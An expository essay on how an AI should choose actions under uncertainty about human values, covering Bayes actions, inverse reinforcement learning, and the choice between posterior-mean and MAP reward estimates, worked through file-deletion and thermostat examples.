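# How an AI should choose actions when it is uncertain about human values

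## What does it mean for an AI to be uncertain about human values?

An AI system that acts on someone's behalf needs an account of what that person wants. Designers can seldom write this account in full, so researchers have built systems that infer it from evidence such as the person's choices, corrections, and answers to questions. The evidence usually fits several accounts, but the system must still act. In the technical sense, a system is uncertain about human values when it spreads probability across these accounts instead of assuming that one is correct.

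In 2019, the computer scientist Stuart Russell proposed designing AI around this uncertainty. As Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues recount in *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), he argued that an AI's only objective should be to realise human preferences, that it should start out unsure what those preferences are, and that human behaviour should be its ultimate source of information about them. This leaves open which action the AI should take, given the probabilities. Statistics has a standard answer, which a small example can show.

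### The parts of the decision

An AI assistant comes across a folder of old files on its owner's computer. It can delete the files, move them to an archive or leave them where they are. These are its *actions*. What the assistant does not know is how the owner regards the files. Perhaps they are junk to her, perhaps keepsakes. Each possibility is a *value hypothesis*, one candidate account of what she wants, and it takes the form of a *utility function*, which scores outcomes by how good they are according to that account. (For tasks that run over many steps, researchers usually work with a *reward function*, which scores single steps, and add the scores up.)

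| Action | Utility if the files are junk (probability 0.9) | Utility if the files are keepsakes (probability 0.1) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete | 10 | −40 | 5 |
| Archive | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Leave | 0 | 6 | 0.6 |

Each entry in the last column is the sum of an action's utilities, weighted by the probability of each hypothesis. For deletion, that is 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−40) = 5. The numbers are fictional, but it is fairly common for one action to do very well if the likely hypothesis is true and very badly if it is false, while another is tolerable either way. Adding the utilities also assumes that a unit of utility means the same thing under both hypotheses, which is harder to justify than it looks.

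The probabilities come from Bayes' rule. Before the assistant has any evidence, it gives each value hypothesis θ a *prior* probability p(θ). The *likelihood* p(D | θ) is the probability that the evidence D would have turned up if θ were true. Multiplying the two, and dividing by the total over all hypotheses so that the results sum to one, gives the *posterior*:

$$p(\theta \mid D) = \frac{p(D \mid \theta)\,p(\theta)}{\sum_{\theta'} p(D \mid \theta')\,p(\theta')}$$

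In the table, the posterior is 0.9 for junk and 0.1 for keepsakes. A designer could keep only the most probable hypothesis, called the *maximum a posteriori* (MAP) estimate. The assistant would then treat the files as junk and leave the −40 out of its calculation.

One more ingredient is a *loss function* L(a, θ), which gives a number for how bad action a is if hypothesis θ is true. The simplest choice is the utility with its sign reversed; another is regret, the shortfall from the best action available under the same hypothesis. The *posterior expected loss* of an action is its loss averaged over the hypotheses, with the posterior as weights, and the *Bayes action* a* is the action for which this average is lowest:

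$$a^* = \arg\min_{a} \sum_{\theta} p(\theta \mid D)\,L(a,\theta)$$

If loss is minus utility, minimising expected loss is the same as maximising expected utility. The three expected losses are then −5, −4 and −0.6, so the Bayes action is to delete. An assistant that follows this rule accepts a one-in-ten chance of destroying something its owner treasures in exchange for a tidier disk, a trade many people would object to.

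The rule comes as much from work on industrial and military testing as from philosophy. In *Statistical Decision Functions* (1950), Wald treated statistical problems as choices among actions whose merit depends on an unknown state of the world, and attached a loss to each wrong choice. One of his examples is a buyer who must accept or reject a batch of goods after inspecting a few. Wald used prior probabilities mostly as a mathematical convenience, but in 1954 Leonard Savage built a theory of rational choice on them, interpreting them as the decision-maker's own degrees of belief (Giocoli, *From Wald to Savage*, 2011).

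On this personal reading, an action is Bayes-optimal only relative to a set of beliefs and a loss function, as Bickford Smith and colleagues stress in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025), and those beliefs may not match reality. If the files the assistant deleted turn out to be keepsakes, deletion was still the Bayes action given its beliefs, but the owner no longer has them. Bickford Smith and colleagues also revive an older proposal to measure an agent's uncertainty by the loss it still expects when it chooses its Bayes action. If the task is to estimate a number and the loss is the squared error, this measure is the variance. Under this measure, the assistant's uncertainty depends on the decision it faces. An even split between two hypotheses that differ only over the owner's taste in music adds nothing to the expected loss from handling her files.

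Representing values as utility functions is a substantial assumption. Its usual defence is a family of theorems, the best known by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, which show that a utility function can represent any preferences that obey certain axioms of rationality. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, object that people construct their preferences from reasons and values, and that some of those values resist measurement on a common scale. If the objection holds, a posterior over utility functions omits part of what the person cares about, however much evidence the AI gathers. Most technical work relies on the assumption.

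### From choices to probabilities

Where would a figure like 0.9 come from? The best-developed answer is *inverse reinforcement learning*, the problem of working out which reward function someone is pursuing from how they behave and from a model of their surroundings. Early methods returned a single reward function. In 2007 Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, argued that behaviour usually carries too little information for that. Their illustration is an agent that keeps returning to one state, from which its preferred action leads back to the same state with probability 0.4 and on to two others with probability 0.3 each. The agent may value the state it returns to, or it may value either of the other two and be using the first as a way to get there. All three accounts explain the behaviour, so Ramachandran and Amir keep a probability distribution over reward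 functions. (For some rival accounts, even unlimited observation would not separate them.)

To get a likelihood, the AI needs a model of how wants turn into choices. The usual model supposes that people choose better actions exponentially more often. If R is the person's reward function, the probability that they choose action a in situation s is

$$P(a \mid s, R) = \frac{e^{\beta Q^*(s,a;R)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{\beta Q^*(s,a';R)}}$$

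Here Q*(s, a; R), the *optimal Q-value*, is the expected total reward from taking action a now and acting as well as possible from then on, with later rewards counting for less. Each extra unit of Q-value multiplies the odds of an action by e to the power β, where β is a rationality coefficient. When β is zero, the person picks uniformly at random, and as β grows, the probability that they pick the best action approaches certainty.

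Researchers call this Boltzmann rationality, after a distribution from physics, and use it partly because it is convenient. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues list several justifications, including that the formula satisfies an axiom of the psychologist Duncan Luce, under which the relative odds of choosing two options do not depend on which other options are available. They also note that other models of a fallible chooser are plausible. Still, the formula is versatile, and researchers have used versions of it to interpret stated comparisons between two options, and even ordinary sentences, as evidence about reward.

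Ramachandran and Amir also assume that the person is trying to collect reward, not merely exploring, and that their way of choosing stays the same over time. Given the reward function, each choice then counts as separate evidence, so the likelihood of a whole record of behaviour is the product of the likelihoods of its steps.

The files supply a case small enough to work by hand. Suppose the assistant starts with a prior of 0.5 on each hypothesis. Twice in the past month a reminder offered to copy the old files to a backup drive, and twice the owner dismissed it. If the files are junk, let dismissing the reminder be worth 1.1 units more to her than making the copy; if they are keepsakes, let making the copy be worth 1.1 units more. Set β to 1. Then

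- under the junk hypothesis, she dismisses a reminder with probability e^1.1 / (e^1.1 + 1), or about 0.75;
- under the keepsakes hypothesis, she dismisses it with probability 1 / (e^1.1 + 1), or about 0.25.

After the first dismissal, the probability of junk is (0.5 × 0.75) / (0.5 × 0.75 + 0.5 × 0.25) = 0.75. Using this posterior as the prior for the second dismissal gives (0.75 × 0.75) / (0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25) = 0.9, the figure in the table.

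The assistant's conclusion depends heavily on β. If β were zero, the dismissals would carry no information and the assistant's probability of junk would stay at 0.5. If β were 0.5, which assumes the owner chooses less carefully, the same two dismissals would put that probability at about 0.75. Deletion would then have an expected utility of −2.5, and archiving, still at 4, would become the Bayes action. Deletion beats archiving only when the probability of junk is above 0.88. Ramachandran and Amir treat β as a given parameter of the model, so a designer who misjudges how carefully someone chooses also misjudges how much the choices reveal.

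The designer must also choose a prior. Ramachandran and Amir suggest a uniform prior for an AI that knows nothing in advance, a prior concentrated around zero when most situations probably do not matter to the person, and a prior with peaks at both extremes when a few goal states matter a great deal. The prior still matters when the only evidence is two dismissed reminders. If the assistant had started with a probability of 0.2 that the files were junk, instead of 0.5, it would have ended at about 0.69 and archived them.

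An exact posterior is easy to calculate for two hypotheses, but usually out of reach for a realistic reward function, which gives a number to every situation the system might meet. Ramachandran and Amir instead draw samples from the posterior by a random walk through the space of reward functions. Each step requires only the ratio of two probabilities, but the best behaviour has to be found again as the candidate reward changes. Bajgar and colleagues reduce this computation by fitting a distribution to the Q-values first and deducing the rewards from them. They tested the method on 100 random grid worlds of 64 squares, with five short demonstrations in each. Its 90 per cent credible intervals, which should contain the true reward nine times in ten, did so in 90 per cent of squares. The figure was 52 per cent for the closest earlier method built for large problems, so an AI that relied on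 that method would have been badly overconfident about what its demonstrator wanted.

Bajgar and colleagues also trained their method on two Atari games from raw screen images, which they describe as a first for Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning. This is an advance in scale, but the demonstrators in both the grid worlds and the Atari games were programs that chose their moves by the exponential formula. The tests therefore show that the inference works when the model of choice is correct, but not how well that model fits people. Applications outside the laboratory, including route-finding in Google Maps, have generally learned a single reward function rather than a posterior over reward functions.

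### What an action causes and how good the result is

The assistant may be unsure what its actions will do, as well as what its owner wants. Uncertainty about cause and effect is easy to confuse with uncertainty about values because both end up in the same average. The standard model of step-by-step decisions, the *Markov decision process*, separates them. A transition function gives the probability of each next state after each action, and a reward function scores the states or steps. Ramachandran and Amir assume the transition function is known and treat only the reward function as uncertain, while Bajgar and colleagues allow for cases where the AI must learn about both.

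The −40 in the table could itself be the expected utility of a gamble of this kind. Suppose there is a 0.8 chance that deletion destroys the only copy of the files and a 0.2 chance that a backup survives. If the files are keepsakes, permanent loss has a utility of −50 and a surviving backup leaves the owner at 0, so the expected utility of deletion is 0.8 × (−50) + 0.2 × 0 = −40. If the files are junk, deletion has a utility of 10 whether or not a copy survives. Each entry in the table is an average over possible outcomes under one value hypothesis, and the assistant then averages the entries over the hypotheses, weighted by the posterior. Different evidence bears on each step. Inspecting the backup drive could let the assistant replace the 0.8 with something close to 0 or 1, but it would not show whether the owner treasures the files. Asking her about them would help with that, though the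 state of the drive would remain uncertain.

Uncertainty about values is harder to separate from uncertainty about consequences while the AI is still learning what someone wants. An action's Q-value depends on where the action leads, so an assistant that is wrong about the consequences of its owner's choices will misread her values as well. If the assistant assumes that the backup takes a few seconds when it actually ties up the computer for an hour, it will count two dismissed reminders as evidence that she does not care about the files, when she may only have been busy.

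## What does minimising expected loss tell the AI to do?

The assistant in the files example deletes the files because deletion has the highest expected utility. It could also reach this choice by averaging the two utility functions into one and acting as if that average were certainly what the owner wants. The two methods lead to the same choice as long as the AI can learn nothing more before it finishes acting and a few other conditions hold. So an AI that is very unsure what someone wants can behave exactly like one that is certain.

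### Averaging the value hypotheses

Suppose action a leads to outcome o with probability P(o | a), and hypothesis θ gives that outcome the utility u_θ(o). The action's expected utility averages over both the hypotheses and the outcomes:

$$EU(a) = \sum_{\theta} p(\theta \mid D) \sum_{o} P(o \mid a)\, u_\theta(o) = \sum_{o} P(o \mid a)\, \bar{u}(o), \qquad \bar{u}(o) = \sum_{\theta} p(\theta \mid D)\, u_\theta(o)$$

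The middle step only swaps the order of the two sums. This works because the formula is linear in the utilities, meaning that it multiplies them by probabilities and adds the results, without squaring them or picking out the smallest. After the swap, the formula depends on the posterior only through ū, the average utility of each outcome. The averages are 5 for deleting the files, 4 for archiving them and 0.6 for leaving them alone. The assistant therefore deletes the files, just as it would if it were certain that these were its owner's utilities.

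Chajewska, Koller and Parr (2000) already called this result well known in *Making Rational Decisions using Adaptive Utility Elicitation*. Their example was advice on prenatal testing. The available tests can detect a chromosomal abnormality but raise the risk of miscarriage, so the best choice depends heavily on how a woman regards each possibility. Clinicians had often applied one "universal" utility function to every patient, which led to a blanket recommendation of testing for women over 35. Chajewska and colleagues instead treated a patient's utilities as a random draw from a distribution over the population, and found the best strategy by giving each outcome its mean utility. But before the system asks a woman any questions, it treats her as the average patient, so it gives any two women of the same age the same advice, however widely utilities vary across the population.

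Minimising expected loss can also favour an action that is not the best one under any single hypothesis. Let q be the probability that the files are keepsakes. The expected utility is then 10(1 − q) − 40q, or 10 − 50q, for deleting the files, 4 for archiving them and 6q for leaving them. As before, deletion stops being best once q passes 0.12. Archiving is then best until q reaches two thirds, and after that the assistant should leave the files where they are. Yet archiving is not the best action under either hypothesis, because the owner would want junk deleted and keepsakes left in place. An assistant that used only the MAP estimate would switch from deleting to leaving at q = 0.5 and would never archive anything.

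### Why regret gives the same answer

Regret looks like a more cautious thing to minimise, because it draws attention to what the person could have had. Write U_θ(a) for the expected utility of action a if hypothesis θ is true. Averaging the regret of a over the posterior then gives

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{regret}(a)] = \sum_{\theta} p(\theta \mid D) \max_{a'} U_\theta(a') \;-\; EU(a)$$

The first term does not depend on a. Every action's expected regret is therefore the same constant minus its expected utility, so the action with the lowest expected regret has the highest expected utility. For the files, the constant is 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 6 = 9.6.

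| Action | Regret if junk | Regret if keepsakes | Expected regret | Expected utility | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete | 0 | 46 | 4.6 | 5 | 9.6 |
| Archive | 6 | 2 | 5.6 | 4 | 9.6 |
| Leave | 10 | 0 | 9 | 0.6 | 9.6 |

Health economists use the same identity when they compare treatments. *Methods for Communicating the Impact of Parameter Uncertainty* describes charts in which the frontier of the expected-loss curves marks the strategies with the highest expected net benefit.

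Regret does not change the choice, but its size can help the assistant decide whether to gather more evidence. If the assistant found out which hypothesis was true before choosing, it could expect 9.6. Its best action at present has an expected value of 5. The difference of 4.6 is the lowest expected regret. *A guide to value of information methods for prioritising research* defines this quantity as the expected value of perfect information, which is an upper limit on what further evidence could be worth. Chajewska and colleagues' system kept asking the patient questions until the expected regret of its recommendation fell below a set threshold.

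The proof also shows that nothing turns on where each utility function has its zero. Adding 100 to every utility under the keepsakes hypothesis would raise the expected utility of all three actions by 10 and leave their order alone. (Multiplying those utilities by a constant is another matter.)

### From one choice to many

Most tasks involve a series of choices, and here the AI has to pick a *policy*, a rule that says what it does in each situation. The averaging result carries over because the value of a fixed policy is linear in the reward. Let R(s) be the reward for being in state s, and let γ, a number below 1, be the factor by which the AI discounts each later step. The value of policy π from a starting state s₀ is

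$$V^{\pi}(s_0, R) = \sum_{s} w_{\pi}(s_0, s)\, R(s)$$

where w_π(s₀, s) is the number of times the AI expects to visit state s, with later visits counting for less. These weights depend on the policy and on how the world works but not on the reward function. The average of V over the posterior is therefore the same weighted sum with each R(s) replaced by its posterior mean, and the policy that maximises it is the optimal policy for the mean reward function.

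The files example shows this if we read the utilities in the original table as totals over many months, with γ = 0.9, so that a reward of 1 every month adds up to 10. Deleted files are worth 1 a month if they are junk and −4 if they are keepsakes. Archived files are worth 0.4 either way, and files left in place are worth 0 if they are junk and 0.6 if they are keepsakes. The probability that they are junk is 0.9, so the mean rewards are 0.5, 0.4 and 0.06 a month. Suppose the assistant archives the files for one month and then deletes them. The discounted visits come to 1 month in the archive and 9 with the files deleted, so the expected value is 0.4 + 9 × 0.5 = 4.9. Calculating the value under each hypothesis and then averaging gives 0.9 × 9.4 + 0.1 × (−35.6), which is also 4.9. Deleting at once gives 5, so the month's delay lowers the expected value by only 0.1.

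Ramachandran and Amir used this linearity to turn a posterior over reward functions into a policy. They list the value of the best possible policy from each state and the value of the chosen policy from each state, both computed with the true reward, and define the *policy loss* as the distance between the two lists. This is regret again, with one entry for each state the AI might start in. They prove that the optimal policy for the mean reward function minimises expected policy loss. A designer can therefore average the sampled reward functions and solve one ordinary planning problem, which is easier than minimising the loss directly.

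Ramachandran and Amir state the theorem for every p-norm, a family of ways to measure the distance. With p = 1, the loss adds up the regrets from all the starting states, and the theorem follows from the argument above. It also holds for any p if only one starting state counts. Beyond that it can fail. Take two equally likely hypotheses, X and Y, and two starting states with two options in each:

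| Starting state and option | Regret if X is true | Regret if Y is true |
|---|---|---|
| State 1, option A | 10 | 0 |
| State 1, option B | 0 | 11 |
| State 2, option C | 0 | 10 |
| State 2, option D | 11 | 0 |

Maximising mean reward selects A and C, each of which has an expected regret of 5, compared with 5.5 for its alternative. With p = 2, the loss is the square root of the sum of squared regrets. Choosing A and C then gives a loss of 10 under either hypothesis, while choosing A and D gives a loss of about 14.9 under X and 0 under Y, or 7.4 on average. Comparing expected regrets in each state is no longer enough to choose the actions, because the loss also depends on whether large regrets occur under the same hypothesis.

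The gap does little harm to Ramachandran and Amir's experiments, which measured policy loss with p = 1. They tested their method on randomly generated problems with between 10 and 1,000 states, and its policies lost substantially less than those of an earlier algorithm that returns a single reward function.

### Uncertainty without caution

Two posteriors that give each action the same average utility lead to the same behaviour, however different they are otherwise. Suppose the probability that the files are keepsakes is only 0.01, but if they are, they are the last photographs of someone who has died, so deleting them has a utility of −490 and leaving them has a utility of 60. With the other utilities unchanged, the averages are again 5, 4 and 0.6. The assistant deletes the files, as it does when there is a one-in-ten chance of a much smaller loss, and as it would if it knew that deletion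 was worth 5.

By the averaging theorem, an AI's doubt about its account of human values changes its behaviour only by changing the average, so doubt need not make it more cautious. If new evidence raises the probability of keepsakes from 0.1 to 0.2, the assistant will stop deleting, but it would also stop if it became certain that deletion was worth 0.

Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, ran into this problem with a robot whose designer had written a reward function for grass, dirt and a target, but had not thought of lava. The robot treats the written reward as evidence about what the designer wanted. Since no lava appeared where she tested it, reward functions that punish, ignore or reward lava all fit the evidence equally well. If the prior on lava is symmetric around zero, its average reward is zero, and a robot that maximises expected reward will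 cross lava as if it were neutral. The researchers note that planning this way would "ignore the reward uncertainty we have worked so hard to achieve". To make the robot cautious, they gave up the expected-loss rule and had it plan for the worst of a set of sampled reward functions.

A defender of the rule can answer that the utilities already reflect whatever caution the person has. One standard way to measure a utility is to ask which gamble someone would accept in place of a sure thing. On the keepsakes hypothesis, deletion has a utility of −40, archiving 4 and leaving the files 6, so the owner would be indifferent between archiving and a gamble that leaves the files in place with a probability of about 0.96 and otherwise deletes them. These utilities already include her dislike of risking the files, and if the assistant seems reckless, perhaps the −40 should be lower. I think this reply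 works for risks the owner has weighed, such as a faulty backup drive. It is weaker for the risk that the assistant has misread her, because her choices between gambles over outcomes don't show how she feels about that risk.

### When the averages are not enough

The result holds only if the AI gets no later information about values, the value hypotheses share one scale, the loss is linear in utility, and uncertainty about values is independent of uncertainty about the world. If any of these conditions fails, the best action may be different.

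The proof for policies held the weights w_π fixed across the hypotheses. That assumption can fail if the assistant will find out more, because it can then choose a policy that visits different states depending on what it learns. Suppose the owner is certain to mention within a month whether she wants the files. The assistant can archive them now, then delete them if they are junk or put them back if they are keepsakes. This is worth 9.4 if they are junk and 5.8 if they are keepsakes, for an expected value of 9.04. Deleting at once is still worth 5. An assistant that was certain of the average utilities would still delete at once, because it would have nothing to learn from her, so the two assistants no longer behave identically.

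Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) point out in *The Off-Switch Game* that the usual argument for ignoring uncertainty about reward assumes the AI cannot learn more about it. An AI that a person can turn off can learn more, because her reaching for the switch is evidence about what she wants. A similar problem arises when an AI is learning how its surroundings work. *Variance-Based Rewards for Approximate Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2012) describes planning with the average model as a "myopic approximation", since the AI updates its beliefs as it acts but plans as if it never would. One remedy is to add a bonus to the reward for actions whose effects are still uncertain, which makes up for some of the value of learning that the plan leaves out.

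Independence matters because the average of a product equals the product of the averages only when the two quantities are uncorrelated. In the earlier case, deletion has a 0.2 chance of leaving a surviving backup, and the utility is −50 if keepsakes are lost for good and 0 if a backup survives. Suppose the probability of keepsakes is also 0.2. If the two questions are unrelated, deletion has an expected utility of 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−40) = 0, and the assistant should archive. But people tend to back up what they treasure. If keepsakes have a backup with probability 0.8 and junk with probability 0.05, the overall chance of a backup is still 0.2, but deletion now has an expected utility of 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−10) = 6 and beats archiving. An assistant that averaged the utilities and the backup odds separately would still calculate 0 and archive. *Model-Based Uncertainty in Value Functions* (2023),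 which calculates how uncertain a policy's value is, explicitly assumes that rewards and transitions are independent when both are unknown.

Even with independence, a planner can use a single average only for rewards, not for models of the world. Suppose a backup service either always works or never works, with equal odds. The chance that two attempts both fail is one half, but a planner that assumed the service works half the time would calculate one quarter. The planner should work out the visits under each model, then average them.

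Even a modest change to the common scale can change the decision. Multiplying every utility under the keepsakes hypothesis by 1.25 describes the same preferences, since it changes neither the order of the outcomes nor the gambles the owner would accept. But deletion then has an expected utility of 4 and archiving 4.1, so the assistant archives. Boutilier (2002), in *A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems*, uses the averaging result but warns in a footnote that the utility functions must be calibrated against one another, and suggests that readers uneasy about this can think in terms of money instead. Boutilier (2003) addressed the problem directly and found that decisions made by averaging over utility functions are sensitive to how each function is represented.

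Using either minus utility or regret as the loss favours deletion, but a designer who thinks one large regret is worse than many small ones might square the regrets before averaging them. The expected loss is then 0.1 × 46² = 211.6 for deletion, 0.9 × 6² + 0.1 × 2² = 32.8 for archiving, and 90 for leaving the files. The assistant should now archive, although its posterior and utilities haven't changed.

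## How much depends on the loss function?

Regret, whether squared or not, is a loss on actions. Researchers who learn reward functions often use a loss on estimates instead, which measures how far an estimate of someone's values is from the truth. They then have the AI act as if the estimate were correct. An estimate can be close to the truth by this measure and still lead to a bad action.

### A loss on estimates and a loss on actions

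Ramachandran and Amir choose the loss to fit the task. For a task such as describing how a poker program's opponent values money or particular hands, they measure the distance between the estimated and true rewards. If the aim is to learn how to act by watching an expert, they use the policy loss.

These measures can disagree in both directions. Suppose the files are keepsakes and the assistant overestimates the utility of all three actions by 100. Its estimates are far off, but it still leaves the files alone, so its regret is zero. Now suppose it can choose among 1,000 file operations, and the best is leaving the files alone, which has a utility of 6. It estimates 999 of the utilities correctly but gives deletion a utility of 10 instead of −40. The average error is only 0.05, but the assistant chooses deletion because it has the highest estimate, and its regret is 46.

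Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025), in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, call this an error-regret mismatch. They say it arises mainly because optimising a policy leads the AI into situations that were rare in the data it learned the rewards from. They also prove that a sufficiently low expected error guarantees low regret even in the worst case, but the required error can be hard to reach. In the example above, the average error would have to be below 0.046 to rule out deletion.

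### What each loss selects

In some decisions, the AI's estimate of what someone prefers is also its action. Suppose an AI sets the heating in someone's flat and believes there is a 0.6 probability that she prefers 18 degrees and a 0.4 probability that she prefers 26. The table shows the expected loss of three settings under four loss functions. In the last row, each degree too cold is three times as bad as each degree too warm.

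| Loss function | Set to 18 | Set to 21.2 | Set to 26 | Best setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–1 (any miss costs 1) | 0.4 | 1 | 0.6 | 18, the mode |
| Absolute error | 3.2 | 3.84 | 4.8 | 18, the median |
| Squared error | 25.6 | 15.36 | 38.4 | 21.2, the mean |
| Lopsided linear error | 9.6 | 7.68 | 4.8 | 26, the 0.75 quantile |

The 0–1 loss is the simplest. Its expected value is the probability of missing, so the best choice is the most probable temperature. For squared error, let x be the setting, θ the temperature she prefers and m the posterior mean of θ. Then

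$$\mathbb{E}[(x-\theta)^2] = (x-m)^2 + \mathrm{Var}(\theta)$$

The variance does not depend on x, so the best setting is m, which is 0.6 × 18 + 0.4 × 26 = 21.2.

For absolute error, imagine turning the thermostat up slightly. This makes things worse if she prefers the current setting or something cooler, and better if she prefers something warmer. It pays to keep turning it up as long as more than half of the probability lies above the current setting, so the best place to stop is the median. If the two kinds of error have different costs per degree, the balance point moves to the setting where

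$$P(\theta \le x) = \frac{c_{\text{cold}}}{c_{\text{cold}} + c_{\text{warm}}}$$

With costs of 3 and 1, the right-hand side is 0.75. Only 0.6 of the probability lies at 18 degrees, so the AI has to go up to 26 to reach 0.75. It would choose 26 whenever a degree too cold cost more than 1.5 times as much as a degree too warm.

Under squared error, the AI chooses 21.2 degrees, a temperature it is certain she does not prefer. That is reasonable if her discomfort grows with the square of the error, because being 8 degrees out is then four times as bad as being 4 degrees out. But if she finds anything more than 2 degrees out equally unbearable, 21.2 is sure to fail, while 18 has a 0.6 chance of success.

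*Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (Gneiting, 2009) adds a qualification about the mode. When a quantity can take any value in a continuous range, the probability of hitting it exactly is usually zero, so the 0–1 loss needs a margin of tolerance. The best choice is then the value with the most probability within that margin of it, which approaches the mode only as the margin shrinks. With a tolerance of 4 degrees either way, the AI could set the thermostat to 22 and be certain of an acceptable result.

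The averaging theorem averages utilities, so it does not by itself favour 21.2, which is the average of the two preferred temperatures. If the person's utility falls by 1 for each degree of error, her average utility peaks at 18. Averaging the temperatures gives a different answer because her utility is not linear in the temperature she prefers.

Gneiting shows that the best forecast can differ widely between loss functions, even when the forecaster's beliefs are exactly right. He simulated a volatile asset price and compared a statistician, who knew how the simulation worked and always reported the true mean, with an optimist who always forecast 5 and a pessimist who always forecast 0.05. Across 100,000 forecasts, the statistician had the lowest squared error. But the pessimist did slightly better than the statistician on absolute error, 0.96 to 0.97, and far better on percentage error,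 while the optimist had the lowest error relative to the forecast.

The statistician had the correct distribution but did badly on these measures because she reported the wrong feature of it. The best report was 0.455 times the mean for absolute error, 2.366 times the mean for relative error, and as close to zero as possible for percentage error. Gneiting concludes that whoever asks for a single number should name the loss in advance or say which feature of the distribution they want. A request for an AI's "best guess" at what someone wants does neither.

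### Why the most probable hypothesis ignores the stakes

The MAP estimate is the hypothesis least likely to be wrong, but it doesn't depend on how bad a mistake would be. Suppose the probability that the files are keepsakes rises from 0.1 to 0.15. Deletion then has an expected utility of only 2.5, so an assistant that follows the expected-loss rule archives the files. An assistant that acts on the MAP estimate still deletes them, and would do so even if losing keepsakes had a utility of −4,000.

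Applying the 0–1 loss to actions does not help. If the loss is 1 whenever the assistant does not choose the best action under the true hypothesis, deleting the files has an expected loss of 0.15 and leaving them has an expected loss of 0.85. Archiving has an expected loss of 1, the worst possible, because it is not the best action under either hypothesis and this loss gives no credit for a safe second best.

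The MAP estimate can also change when the designer divides the hypotheses differently. Suppose junk has a probability of 0.6 and keepsakes 0.4. If the designer splits junk into duplicates and expired downloads, with a probability of 0.3 each, keepsakes becomes the most probable hypothesis, although nothing about the owner has changed. The expected utilities stay the same as long as each action has the same utility under both new hypotheses as it had under junk.

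Ramachandran and Amir make the related point that the posterior in inverse reinforcement learning typically has several peaks, so the highest may not represent the rest. The thermostat's posterior has two peaks, and the mean temperature also looks like a poor summary of it. An AI that calculates the expected loss of each setting needs neither the highest peak nor the mean.

### The case against the average

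Choi and Kim (2011) recommend the opposite in *MAP Inference for Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They note that the posterior mean averages over the whole space of reward functions, including infinitely many that are inconsistent with what the expert did, so it can favour a policy quite unlike the expert's. They consider the MAP estimate more robust because it depends only on the peak of the posterior. They also show that five earlier methods of inverse reinforcement learning, most of them not presented as Bayesian, amount to finding a MAP estimate under some choice of prior and likelihood.

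The example is a row of five positions. One action moves the agent right with probability 0.6 and left with probability 0.4, and the other always takes it to the left end. The true reward is 0.1 at the left end, 1 at the right end and 0 in between. With a discount factor of 0.9, the best policy is to try to move right from every position, and the demonstrations show an expert doing this. The learner knows the three middle rewards and has to estimate the two at the ends, which lie between 0 and 1. For each, it starts with a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 and a peak at the true value.

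Despite this helpful start, the policy for the posterior mean stays at the left end once it gets there. With a uniform prior, it also returns there from the adjacent position. The MAP estimate leads to the correct policy in both cases. The survey *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016) repeats the objection and says that using the posterior mean "may not be a good idea".

But the mean-reward policy maximises expected value under the learner's posterior. If the learner ought to hold that posterior, staying at the left end is the better bet, even though the expert did otherwise. It is a poor bet under the true rewards, so the learner's beliefs may be the problem.

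The prior is less helpful than it looks. Cutting the two normal distributions off at 0 and 1 moves their means from 0.1 and 1 to about 0.47 and 0.54. The true reward function is therefore the mode of the prior but far from its mean, which gives the MAP estimate an advantage. If an agent that bumps into either end of the row stays where it is, moving right from the left end is worthwhile only when the right-hand reward is at least 3.9 times the left-hand one. The true ratio is 10, but the ratio of the prior means is less than 1.2, so an agent that used the prior means would stay at the left end. A uniform prior gives a total probability of only about 0.13 to the reward functions for which the expert's policy is optimal.

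In Choi and Kim's analysis, a policy is optimal for exactly those reward functions that satisfy a set of linear inequalities. If several reward functions satisfy them, so does any average of those functions. The posterior mean can therefore lead to a policy different from the expert's only because the posterior still gives weight to reward functions under which the expert made mistakes. This expert made no mistakes, and a learner that assumed a more careful expert, by using a higher rationality coefficient β, would give those functions less weight.

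The example is therefore stronger evidence against the prior and the assumption that the expert is careless than against averaging. Choi and Kim can reply that the MAP estimate still finds the right policy under a uniform prior, which has no peak to help it. Designers often choose a prior for convenience, and in a space of hundreds of rewards such a prior may put most of its weight on values that nobody holds. That weight affects averaging more than it affects a MAP estimate, although the MAP estimate also ignores the stakes, as the files example shows.

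### How the two estimates perform

Choi and Kim also compared the estimates in simulated grids divided into regions, each with its own reward weight. They gave the learner ten recorded 50-step journeys by an expert, and averaged the results over ten such datasets. The table shows how far the value of the learned policy fell short of the expert's, so lower is better. They drew the true weights from the Gaussian prior.

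| Grid and number of regions | Mean, Gaussian prior | MAP, Gaussian prior | Mean, uniform prior | MAP, uniform prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 × 24, 36 regions | 2.21 | 0.16 | 1.38 | 0.13 |
| 24 × 24, 144 regions | 0.54 | 0.45 | 0.80 | 0.57 |
| 32 × 32, 64 regions | 0.50 | 0.41 | 0.35 | 1.63 |
| 32 × 32, 256 regions | 0.90 | 0.77 | 2.24 | 1.34 |

Choi and Kim describe the MAP estimate as consistently better than the mean, both in value and in distance from the true weights. That is true under the Gaussian prior. Under the uniform prior, the mean was closer to the true weights in all four comparisons but led to the worse policy in three of them.

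The Gaussian results are puzzling because an exact calculation with the right prior and the right model of the expert would make the mean-reward policy at least as good on average as the MAP policy. But the model was slightly wrong, because the expert always chose the best action while the likelihood allowed for mistakes. The mean also came from random sampling, which took much longer to converge than the search for the MAP estimate, and with only ten data sets, the results could partly be due to chance. MAP's speed is still an advantage, and Choi and Kim report no result for the mean in the two largest problems, which had 576 and 1,024 regions.

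In a simplified car race, small differences between reward estimates led to large differences in behavior. The expert liked speed and reached the goal in about 20 steps. Both methods overestimated the weight on high speed, which was actually 0.1. The mean estimate gave high speed a weight of 0.32 and reaching the goal 0.96, while the MAP estimate gave them 0.29 and 1.00. The mean-reward policy took about 33 steps, compared with about 25 for the MAP policy, because it spent longer driving fast around the track. With a more cautious expert, both methods recovered a reward function under which the expert's policy was optimal.

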